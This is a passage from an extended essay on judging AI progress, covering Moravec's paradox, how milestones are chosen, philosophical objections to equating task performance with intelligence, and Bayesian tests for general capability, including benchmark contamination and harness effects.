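The paradox undermines one version of the trend reading, but Moravec used it to build another. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictures human abilities as a landscape and growing computing power as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the peaks. The water covered the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

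In this picture, the height of a place reflects how well evolution prepared people for a task. Chess is low ground because people are bad at it, so a machine's victory there is no great feat, but it does show how high the water is. Moravec thought the water would eventually reach every other task because a computer can run any program.

Moravec estimated how much computing power this would take. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Deep Blue's special chips did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of the brain's total. Moravec thought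 it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brain's power to something as unnatural as chess, and took the close match as support for the estimate. On this basis, cheap machines with the power of a brain would arrive in the 2020s.

The one-thirtieth is a weak check, since Moravec had no independent measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. The prediction about order is more useful because it can be tested, and the evidence so far is mixed. Mitchell's 2021 list of the hardest challenges for machines included carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded sidewalk. Chatbots now converse with people, so machines have met at least part of one of these challenges. Other things that we do without thinking remained difficult for them, which suggests that the hardest tasks differ a good deal in difficulty.

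The picture is also easy to make true by definition. *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces a drawing of it by the physicist Max Tegmark, whose caption defines height as difficulty *for computers*. Under that definition, the water must cover low places before high ones, so the order in which computers master tasks cannot be evidence of anything. Moravec's version is more informative because it bases height on human evolution, which researchers can study without looking at computers.

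Narayanan goes further and rejects the paradox itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, argues that nobody has tested it and that it can't predict which problems will be easy for AI. On this account, the paradox mainly reflects what AI researchers think is worth working on. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, and many are hard for both. These tasks make dull examples, so a collection of striking cases would contain few of them even if there were no general pattern. This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law, but it doesn't justify using human difficulty as a scale for machines. Such a scale would require tasks that are harder for people to be harder for machines too, and a few clear exceptions are enough to cast doubt on that.

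### Who picks the milestones?

The same suspicion applies to the list of milestones. A famous victory over people needs a human champion, so it has to involve something that a few people do extremely well, rather than something almost everyone can do, such as recognising their mother.

Tasks that no person can do are missing too. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, compares researchers who look for intelligence in tasks that people understand to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight because it is easier to see there. Yampolskiy's examples of overlooked tasks include working out passwords from the sound of typing and predicting from a photograph of the retina whether somebody smokes. Narrow systems had done both by 2018. If human difficulty measured complexity, these tasks would rank above Go, since people seem unable to do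 them even with practice.

Tasks also need clear scoring. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that tasks that are easy to measure tend to be easier to automate, and that the remaining human advantages are increasingly in areas that are hard to measure, such as raising a child or running a company. A list of measurable tasks will therefore tend to make machines look closer to general ability than they are.

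The dates depend partly on money. According to Moravec, chess was so prestigious that computer companies donated their best machines to it, while most AI researchers worked with computers that hardly became more powerful between 1960 and 1990. In 1998 a typical AI program could use about 500 million instructions a second, while Deep Blue had the equivalent of 6,000 times as much for chess. If IBM had spent its money on another problem, chess might well have appeared later in the table.

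Research mathematics could have appeared earlier in the table. In 1996, a year before Deep Blue's match victory, a program called EQP proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on an ordinary computer at Argonne National Laboratory. The Navier–Stokes equations are a far more famous problem, and the difference between the two proofs may be enormous, but the label "research mathematics" covers both. Whoever draws up the table can place mathematics before chess or thirty years after it by choosing which theorem counts.

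The shrinking intervals are just as sensitive to which milestones are included. Shah and colleagues also count IBM's Watson, which beat two of the strongest players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. With Watson in the table, the intervals after Deep Blue are 14, 5, 5 and 5 years, so they shrink once and then stay the same.

If folding laundry is added to the table, the tasks no longer get steadily harder for people as the dates get later. Most children can learn to fold laundry, so it belongs far below chess on a scale of human difficulty, and if the pattern held, machines would have mastered it long before 1997. Yet in his January 2026 essay, Narayanan could still write that if Moravec's paradox is true, AI will automate scientific research before it automates folding clothes.

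Laundry belongs on a list about intelligence even though it is physical work. A robot's motors are strong enough to lift a shirt. Much of the difficulty lies in seeing where the cloth is and predicting how it will move, which is an information-processing problem, like chess. Leaving laundry out because it involves hands would remove just the sort of task that Moravec placed on the peaks.

The choice of milestones can't explain the whole trend. No program in 1997 played Go nearly well enough to win as AlphaGo later did, so no selection of examples then could have included such a victory. Machines have kept their old wins and added new ones, including some at tasks for which people could supply very little of the solution. That much holds whichever milestones we choose, but the choice affects how steep the trend looks and whether it appears to be speeding up.

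### No human ceiling

Shah and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from the milestones, one that doesn't depend on a scale of complexity. They assume that people who work on AI safety should prepare for systems that exceed the best human ability, since progress at a task won't stop just because a machine has caught up with the best person. They call this the *no human ceiling* assumption.

A single example, such as Deep Blue, refutes the claim that no machine can outperform the best person at any task, whether or not chess is more complex than multiplication. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the superhuman results as a proof of concept for particular, clearly defined tasks.

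Examples aren't enough to extend the conclusion to other tasks. A chess program's rating doesn't rule out a limit near human level on another task, such as the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect in forecasting. Here Shah and colleagues rely on their failure to find principled arguments that progress would stop at the human level, evidence they call "somewhat anecdotal". They add that many superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so human limits need not apply to them, and that more computing has so far brought more capability. This is reasonable support for preparing for superhuman systems, which is all they need it for, but it falls well short of showing that every task can be done better than the best humans do it.

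The absence of a ceiling also doesn't show that a system is general. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened claims of steady progress toward general AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey has gained height and would gain more in a taller tree, but it can't reach the moon by climbing trees.

Shah and colleagues use different evidence for generality. Early large language models such as GPT-3 had basic abilities in translation, answering questions and arithmetic, and their successors added programming and the interpretation of images, often with no extra training for the task. A single model, OpenAI's o1 (2024), reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming, placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematics Olympiad, and answered a set of graduate-level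 science questions more accurately than people with PhDs. They also cite Deep Blue here, but as the best example of the specialised approach that developers have been moving away from.

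## Is it a category mistake to treat task performance as intelligence?

Almost anyone would consider a person with o1's results in programming, mathematics and science highly intelligent. Some critics think that drawing the same conclusion about a machine is a *category mistake*, because performance and intelligence are different kinds of thing.

In *Descartes' myth*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) explained the category mistake with a story about a foreigner who visits Oxford or Cambridge. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, then asks where the University is. Somebody has to explain that the University is the way the places he has already seen work together, not another building. A newcomer to cricket makes the same mistake if he learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is the keenness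 with which the players do their jobs, not a separate job.

Ryle thought Descartes had made this mistake about the mind. People calculate, plan and make jokes, and Descartes supposed that an invisible thing inside the body must be doing these things. Ryle accepted that people think, but denied that an extra thing inside them does the thinking.

Both sides of the dispute about AI can make the visitor's mistake. An enthusiast makes it by expecting general intelligence to be the next item on a list after chess, Go and mathematics, and a sceptic by watching a machine do everything an intelligent person does and then asking where the intelligence is.

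Ryle, though, thought that intelligence required more than good performance. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, quote Ryle's point that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either of them intelligent. People save that word for whoever regulated the clock or trained the seal. An intelligent performer notices and corrects slips, builds on successes and copes with situations that the training didn't cover. A child who can recite the multiplication table but can't use it to work out how many toes there are in a room with six people has barely begun to learn it. These abilities are all observable, so a machine could in principle show them too.

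Critics who object to treating task performance as intelligence usually mean that success at tasks is poor evidence of intelligence, which is not the charge of a category mistake in the strict sense. Philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives "The number two is blue" as a standard example. This sentence is odd in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is simply false, and its denial, "The number two isn't blue", is just as odd. But "Deep Blue isn't intelligent" is an ordinary sentence, and critics of AI often say such things. If that sentence makes sense and is true, then "Deep Blue is intelligent" also makes sense and is false. Critics have several different reasons for thinking that task success is poor evidence of intelligence, and it is possible to accept one and reject the rest.

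### Skill and intelligence

Treating task performance as intelligence may be a mistake partly because a skill doesn't show how it was acquired. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with learning other things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that we can't make the same inference about a program, which may have reached the same level by another route. In the 1970s, many people thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought. Deep Blue won by searching through positions, and its builders learned little about human thinking from the victory.

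Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's *priors* (what it knows at the start), its *experience* (the practice or data it gets), and how far the new situations differ from those it has already met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither knew about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

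Priors and experience matter because developers can use either to increase a program's skill without making it more intelligent. For example, an engineer could solve one puzzle from an IQ test and write the answer into a program. The program would then solve the puzzle, but the only intelligence involved would be the engineer's. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

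Developers can also make a program more skilled by giving it more data. For example, a program could store a good move for each of an enormous number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and make the same move. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Adding more situations would improve its play without making it any better at learning something else.

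Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

When a program learns, it is harder to say where the intelligence lies. Chollet's formal scheme separates the *intelligent system*, which learns, from the *skill program* it produces. For a game-playing network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. If we apply this to AlphaZero, the network wins at Go, but any intelligence belongs to the procedure that trained it. Judging how intelligent that procedure is would require knowing how much practice it needed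 and how many other tasks it could learn.

One could object that Chollet has simply chosen a demanding definition. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Deep Blue clearly meets that definition. The news site The Decoder reports that Chollet prefers the view of another founder, John McCarthy, that intelligence means solving new problems without preparation. But Chollet allows that other definitions may be valid for other purposes. His own is meant to help researchers build systems that can adapt.

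A better reply is that a system can learn inefficiently and still be able to do many things. A system that needs 45,000 years of practice is a very poor learner, but it may still win. If developers gave a system enough skill at enough tasks, it could do a wide range of things. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when people only want the task done as specified. But he argues that developers can't prepare a system for situations they haven't foreseen, and a robot or a personal assistant will meet plenty of those.

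The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case for Chollet than chess, because developers could not have stored an answer that nobody had. They could still have used training to give the system a lot of skill at proving similar results, and under his definition of intelligence it matters how similar those results were. That similarity is difficult to measure for a system trained on much of the world's mathematics.

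Chollet's objection allows for intelligent machines, because it specifies the kind of test they would have to pass. ARC Prize still uses his definition, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes applying it by comparing the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar environment with a human baseline. But in a remark that Willison quotes, Chollet said that solving the much simpler ARC-AGI-1 puzzles shows that a system has something beyond memorised skill, not how intelligent it is.

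### Capability and understanding

Other critics look at how a system represents what it knows. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish *emergent capability* from *emergent intelligence*. (The third author is Melanie Mitchell, who had asked for whom Go was supposed to be challenging.)

In the study of complex systems, *emergence* means roughly that a system with many parts comes to have a much simpler description that still predicts its behavior. The physics of fluids, for example, uses quantities such as pressure without tracking every molecule. AI researchers have used the word more loosely, for abilities that appear suddenly as models get bigger. In one set of tests, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

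Krakauer and colleagues don't accept a jump in scores as proof of emergence. In their view, a model has an emergent capability only if it has formed a simpler internal representation that accounts for its success. A model that learned only from lists of legal Othello moves may be an example, since researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Another study instead found a large "bag of heuristics".

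Emergent intelligence requires a system to use such simplified representations to solve a broad range of problems. People often do this by analogy. Physicists, for instance, use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues describe this intelligence as "less is more", because it solves many problems with a few ideas.

A pocket calculator has capability without intelligence in this sense. It contains efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it can't recognize similarities between them or adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models will probably exceed people at many tasks as calculators do. They argue that a gifted mathematician is very different from a huge collection of calculators, and is often rather bad at calculating. The mathematician explains more and more with a modest number of ideas, whereas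 a model may be doing "more with more". The 57 million tokens that o3 used on each puzzle would fit that description.

They also describe experiments in which monkeys and people learned to pair symbols according to two different sets of rules. Both gradually developed, by trial and error, a similar pattern of brain activity that kept the sets apart. People could also reach this pattern within minutes when told the rule, because they understood the sentence. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had shown instruction reorganising a language model in this way. Language models do follow written rules they have just been given, so researchers would have to look at what happens inside a model to find out whether the instruction reorganises it.

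Language models may well not understand what they are doing, but that need not limit what they achieve. Krakauer and colleagues point out that every elegant method has a brute-force alternative that also works, though it may take far more resources. Their comparison with mathematicians has become harder to use, because a year after they made it, AI had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. If the system worked by brute force, then brute force is enough for some of the hardest work mathematicians do. If it instead adapted ideas from one part of mathematics to another, it had at least some of what Krakauer and colleagues mean by intelligence.

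### Are people more than what they get done?

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to describing human intelligence in terms of tasks at all. Vallor raised this objection with Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the International AI Safety Report, at a conference in September 2023. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks what counts as a task, and whether everything people do is one. Playing with a child is intelligent behaviour, but a parent who looks for the most efficient way to get it done has misunderstood its purpose.

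She also thinks the word "superhuman" is misleading because it suggests something like Superman, who has human powers and feelings to an unusual degree. Nobody calls a cheetah or an airplane superhuman, although both are faster than any runner. If beating people at a task were enough, the first superhuman would have been Colossus, the British computer that broke codes during the Second World War. Vallor also thinks AI researchers have changed their goal. Artificial general intelligence used to mean a machine with a mind like ours, but OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out anything nobody pays for.

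Vallor's objection is fair when people infer "better than us" from "better than us at these tasks". It applies less to superhuman performance in the strict sense, which concerns a single task. Calling a chess program superhuman in this sense is like calling a cheetah faster than any human runner, and neither claim is about what it is to be a person.

Bengio replied to Vallor by asking, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" and then why a silicon machine shouldn't be able to perform any computation that a brain performs. Vallor allows that brains may compute, but she rejects the idea that human intelligence is nothing more than solving problems efficiently and predicting the next word. Both could be right, because Bengio was talking about what machines could come to do and Vallor was talking about what people are. They agree that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous and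 that governments urgently need to control them.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger call the comparison "a category error" because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Scientists rely on methods, institutions and a language that other people built up over generations, and their abstract reasoning grows out of what they learned as infants by touching, moving and imitating. They argue that AI systems have no such grounding and take no part in shared moral reasoning. The systems also learn from text that represents a narrow sample of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

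This objection comes closest to Ryle's. If intelligence belongs to a whole society, then drawing a conclusion about human intelligence by comparing a chatbot with one exam candidate is like mistaking one college for the University. But people call individuals intelligent all the time, and it would be strange to tell them they were talking nonsense. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI won't surpass human intelligence *until* machines can take part in collective, ethical life, which makes the obstacle something machines lack but might conceivably gain. Building a better machine would not fix a real category mistake.

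The contrast between collective people and isolated machines is also too sharp, even though language models are a long way from having a shared moral life. They learn from a lopsided written record that many millions of people produced together, and some forecasting programs on Metaculus have several models debate an answer.

### Intelligence as more than one quantity

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) comes closer to alleging a strict category mistake in *The AI Cargo Cult*, where he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argues that minds differ in many ways at once, so intelligence isn't the ladder people picture, with mice near the bottom, geniuses higher up and future machines above them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other respects. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an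 octopus by intelligence. Machines have already passed us at arithmetic and memory, but Kelly expects no single machine to do everything better than we do. Like Andrew Conner, he makes a comparison with industrial machines, none of which can outdo an average person at every physical activity.

Kelly adds an engineer's argument that a design can't be the best at everything, because improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. A general mind should therefore do worse than specialised minds at the jobs they specialise in. The forecasting results are consistent with this, although specialised systems are only about six months ahead of general models. The argument also doesn't show that a general machine would do worse than people, who are not specialised for most of the jobs they do.

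Princeton CITP's blog post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replied that intelligence can be meaningfully compared even if it has many dimensions. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major league center fielder is a far better player than the post's writer because they are better at all of them. Similarly, a machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than people, whatever those dimensions were and however they were weighted.

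This refutes Kelly's claim that the comparison never makes sense, but it works only when one side wins on every dimension. Suppose a person scores 6 out of 10 on each of three abilities, while a machine scores 9, 9 and 2. With equal weights, the machine averages about 6.7 and comes out ahead. If the third ability counts double, the machine's average drops to 5.5 and the person is ahead. The scores don't determine which weighting to use. A commenter on the post added that we know fairly well which skills make up playing center field, but have no comparable list for intelligence. Princeton CITP expects this mix of strengths and weaknesses to last for quite a while, with machines gradually passing people on one dimension after another.

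In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to list and weigh them, so two equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores. Human beings are the usual standard for general intelligence, but we also depend on a narrow set of conditions. We can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

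Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses *familiar intelligence*. AI is likely to be *strange intelligence*, combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways we rarely see in people, sometimes within a single subject. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's argument that AI need not become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. If that is right, there may never be a machine with an ordinary human profile to serve as an early warning.

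Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the *adversarial example*, an image altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier gets it wrong. They cite experiments from 2019 suggesting that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers don't really recognise anything. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle does have a blind spot, but so do people, which is why optical illusions work, and nobody concludes that a person fooled by an illusion lacks general intelligence.

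So neither a foolish error nor a brilliant result shows whether a system has broad ability. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests. These tests are informative about people because a high score may go along with other abilities, but we can't tell from the human evidence whether the same is true of machines.

On this view, a large number of varied tests could still count for or against a machine's general intelligence, because generality is a matter of range. Ryle made a similar point about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that we don't take back the statement that John knows French just because he fails to respond while asleep or drunk, or mistranslates a highly technical treatise. We expect him to cope with most ordinary French most of the time, and we would take the statement back if he couldn't order a coffee or read a newspaper.

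The idea of acceleration is harder to defend than that of broad ability. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he had asked many AI experts for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, and they agreed there was no metric for it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting exponential progress, told him that AI advances one level at a time, with each level requiring exponentially more computation and complexity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a curve of rising intelligence needs a single ordering of intelligences on its vertical axis. Even an ordering would show only which system was ahead, and measuring acceleration also requires a scale with constant units.

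### What is left for a forecaster?

Several of these objections could be correct without changing a forecast of what machines will be able to do, and how soon. A machine may lack understanding, feelings and any place in a community and still write software or find a flaw in a computer network. Colossus, for example, broke codes without any awareness of the war. If Krakauer and colleagues are right about understanding, or Vallor about what it means to be human, that matters a good deal for how we should treat machines and one another, but we can't predict from that alone which tasks machines will take over.

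Chollet's argument and the argument from many dimensions affect forecasts because they limit what can be learned from a single result. After a machine wins at Go, a forecaster needs to know how much practice and built-in knowledge went into the win before expecting anything similar elsewhere. If the machine's strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from a person's, then success at a task people find hard, or failure at one they find easy, is little evidence of how it will do on related tasks.

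The lack of a neutral scale is less of a problem for forecasters than for philosophers, since forecasters can choose weights to suit the question. In October 2025 Vallor compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* agreed that it may be a poor scientific concept but defended it as a description of a product. "Word processor" also names a product rather than a natural kind. The machine does enough of the work of handling text to have changed what offices do, without doing all of it. Similarly, AGI could be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone. Forecasters can ask when that will happen without deciding what intelligence is.

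Vallor's criticism still applies to what such a forecast leaves out, which is any work that nobody has managed to describe as a set of tasks. She sees education as moral and intellectual formation, and complains that schools have reduced it to producing the expected answers to test questions. A program that was superhuman at producing those answers might be a poor substitute for a teacher. A forecaster who counted only the answers would predict too early that programs will replace teachers, or would miss what was lost when they did.

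The objectors' best answer, though, is that understanding affects what a system can do. Krakauer and colleagues value it because it lets people adapt a method from one problem to another. If machines lack it, their abilities should be more fragile than their scores suggest, and should fail when a task changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a person who understood it. Forecasts based on past wins would then be too optimistic, especially for work unlike anything in the training data. On this reading, understanding shows in how a system copes with variations, as it does when the child who knows the multiplication table has to count toes. It is therefore not the sort of thing hidden behind the performance that Ryle warned against.

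This answer turns an argument about words into a prediction that experiments can test. Krakauer and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Several abilities that researchers had described as emergent later turned out not to be general or robust. But language models trained on text could predict how certain physical and mathematical systems would develop over time, without further training for that purpose.

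## What would we expect to see if each reading were right?

As Hawthorne explains in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, evidence raises our confidence in one hypothesis relative to its rival when it is more likely on the first than on the second. Even an impressive result therefore can't help us choose between the two readings if it is equally likely on both.

The *odds form of Bayes' theorem* turns this rule into arithmetic. If *e* is the evidence, then

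P(trend | e) / P(tool | e) = [P(e | trend) / P(e | tool)] × [P(trend) / P(tool)]

The last fraction is the odds on the trend reading before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The middle fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is under each reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. People who start from very different odds can therefore still agree on how much a result should change those odds.

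### A worked example

Suppose an AI system sets a new record at a single task. We would expect such records if the trend reading were right, but we would also expect them if the tool reading were right, because people keep improving their tools. If the record has a probability of 0.9 under both readings (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so neither one such record nor a hundred would change the odds.

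Suppose researchers give one unmodified system several kinds of task that neither it nor its developers have seen before, and it does well. If this result has a probability of 0.6 under the trend reading and 0.1 under the tool reading, it multiplies the odds in favour of the trend reading by six. Someone who began at 50% would rise to about 86%, and a sceptic who began at 20% would rise to 60%.

Failure would also be evidence, but for the tool reading. It has a probability of 0.4 under the trend reading and 0.9 under the tool reading, so it would multiply the odds in favor of the tool reading by 2.25. Someone who began at even odds would then give the trend reading a probability of about 31%.

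The six-to-one ratio assumes that the tasks were new to the system. Suppose there is an even chance that they had leaked into its training data, and that with a leak it would have a 0.9 probability of doing well under either reading. The overall probability of success is then 0.75 under the trend reading and 0.5 under the tool reading, so the ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. Unless a leak is ruled out, the same score loses most of its value as evidence.

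Likelihood ratios can also be multiplied only when the observations are independent. Two independent results with ratios of six to one have a combined ratio of 36 to one, but two similar mathematics tests taken by the same model provide much weaker evidence than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the odds compare only the hypotheses people have thought of, and another might explain the evidence better. One that is easy to overlook is that a model has many separate narrow skills, like a penknife with many blades. The comparison below treats this as a version of the tool reading.

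### Six observations

| Observation | If the tool reading is right | If the trend reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| One system or many | a separate system wins at each task, or one system wins only at tasks its developers added one by one | the same system wins at many unrelated tasks |
| Human effort per new task | stays high, except for close copies of old tasks | keeps falling, even for unfamiliar tasks |
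| Transfer | training on one task does little for others | training on one task helps with others that look quite different |
| Scores after removing the effect of release date | a model that is unusually good at one thing is no more likely to be good at another | a model that is unusually good at one thing tends to be good at others |
| New kinds of task | the system does badly until developers prepare it | the system does well without preparation |
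| Rate of improvement | each task has its own pace, set by the money and work spent on it | many tasks improve together; if capability is accelerating, the common pace also rises |

A single system that wins at many tasks would be surprising if AI progress consisted of separate systems for separate tasks, but not if one system could combine many separate skills. Transfer between tasks and performance on new kinds of task are better evidence of whether a system has general capability or only a collection of such skills.

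Other checks barely help us choose between the readings. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a scale of AI capability and confirms that newer models score higher on it and that its scores agree with people's preferences and another capability index. The paper points out that almost any competent measure would pass these checks.

### Counting the human help

A product sold under one name can pass different requests to different specialised programs. Even a single model usually works inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. If engineers write a new harness for every task, some of the skill is theirs, as it was with Deep Blue.

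The remedy is to run the same model in the same harness on every task. Researchers can also measure how much the harness contributes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares a harness that stays unchanged throughout a run with versions whose memory can change as the system works, in some cases along with their skills and tools. The unchanged version shows how much of any gain comes from more computing. A harness that the system improves by itself is not human help in the same sense, but a study should still report it separately.

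Human effort per task can look low because people did the work earlier. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its third set of puzzles, argues that current reasoning models can automate an area if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers, and that both are expensive to provide. Someone who types a one-sentence request doesn't see that earlier work. A fair count would include the hours people spent writing examples, building practice environments and checking answers for that kind of task, though outsiders will often have to estimate those hours.

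Chollet offers a principle for such counts, *developer-aware generalization*. He treats the developers as part of the system, so a situation is new only if neither they nor the program have encountered it before.

### Practice that looks like generality

A system can do well on a "new" task because the task, or something very like it, was in its training data. Developers can search for overlaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. Outsiders can't do this for a company that keeps its training data secret.

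Hiding a test's name only slightly reduces the chance that a model will recognise it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and removes the benchmark's name and each game's identity. A model released after the games became public might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. The paper therefore treats near-perfect scores as applying only to those public games.

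Even private questions may not be enough if they closely resemble public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could have a model invent millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Little in the private test would then be unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's numbering for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

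ARC Prize's remedy is to make the private tasks a different kind from the public ones. In ARC-AGI-3, players receive no instructions and have to work out what counts as winning. To test whether two games were different enough, the designers checked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. This test borrows the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity but doesn't require finding the shortest possible program.

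Two checks guarded against other misleading results. Programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps had to fail every level after the introductory one, so that lucky guesses would not be mistaken for skill. People also tried the games, because we learn little from a machine's failure at a task nobody can do.

How new a task is matters as much as whether it is new. Chollet distinguishes *local* generalization, such as labelling new photographs of cats and dogs, from *broad* generalization, such as making coffee in any kitchen. *Extreme* generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. The tool reading easily allows for local generalization. Extreme generalization would be much stronger evidence against that reading, so researchers should state in advance which kind they are testing.

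Transfer experiments need training and test tasks that are neither too similar nor too different. *GDPevo* (2026) explains that if the training tasks demonstrate the procedure the test requires, any improvement may come from copying a template. If the two sets have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the system can't transfer what it learns, because there was nothing to transfer. GDPevo has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. It scatters individual rules across the training tasks, recombines them in the test tasks, and specifies what should carry over and what changes. A comparison system should get the same amount of unrelated training, to test whether any extra practice would have had the same effect.

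The choice of tests can also make a system look general. Researchers who choose tests after seeing the scores may favour those that suit current models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, decided beforehand to include only benchmarks with scores from at least 60 models, and only models with scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks. This rule limits the researcher's freedom to pick favourable tests, but it still leaves out tasks that no benchmark covers, such as folding laundry.

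Selection can favour the tool reading too. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to find the remaining gap between AI and people, so low scores on them are weak evidence of how large that gap is on ordinary tasks.

### Removing the effect of the calendar

Strong results by the same models on many different tests may not show a shared ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Scores would therefore rise together over the years even if a different team had improved each skill. Scores could also rise together because models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and companies train with well-known benchmarks in mind.

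Zhu removes the effect of release date by estimating the score expected on each benchmark for a model released on a given date, then analysing only how far each model's actual score is from that estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models released in June 2026 are expected to score 60% in mathematics and 50% in programming. A model that scores 70% and 58% is ten points above expectation in mathematics and eight points above in programming. If most models that score above expectation in mathematics also do so in programming, release date can't be the reason.

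This is a severe test of the trend reading. Newer models are better, as Zhu notes, so the adjustment removes real progress along with coincidence. If general capability had grown at the same pace in every company's models, the adjustment would remove most of that growth. A strong relationship after the adjustment is therefore better evidence for generality than a weak one is against it.

A model's size, like its release date, can raise many scores at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that what looks like a general ability may be a proxy for size, and therefore accounts for size separately. Scores can also be distorted if one model has been trained for a test and another has not. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give every model the same extra training for each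 test before comparing them. This measures what the models can do after equal preparation, but a separate test is needed to show how well they perform without any.

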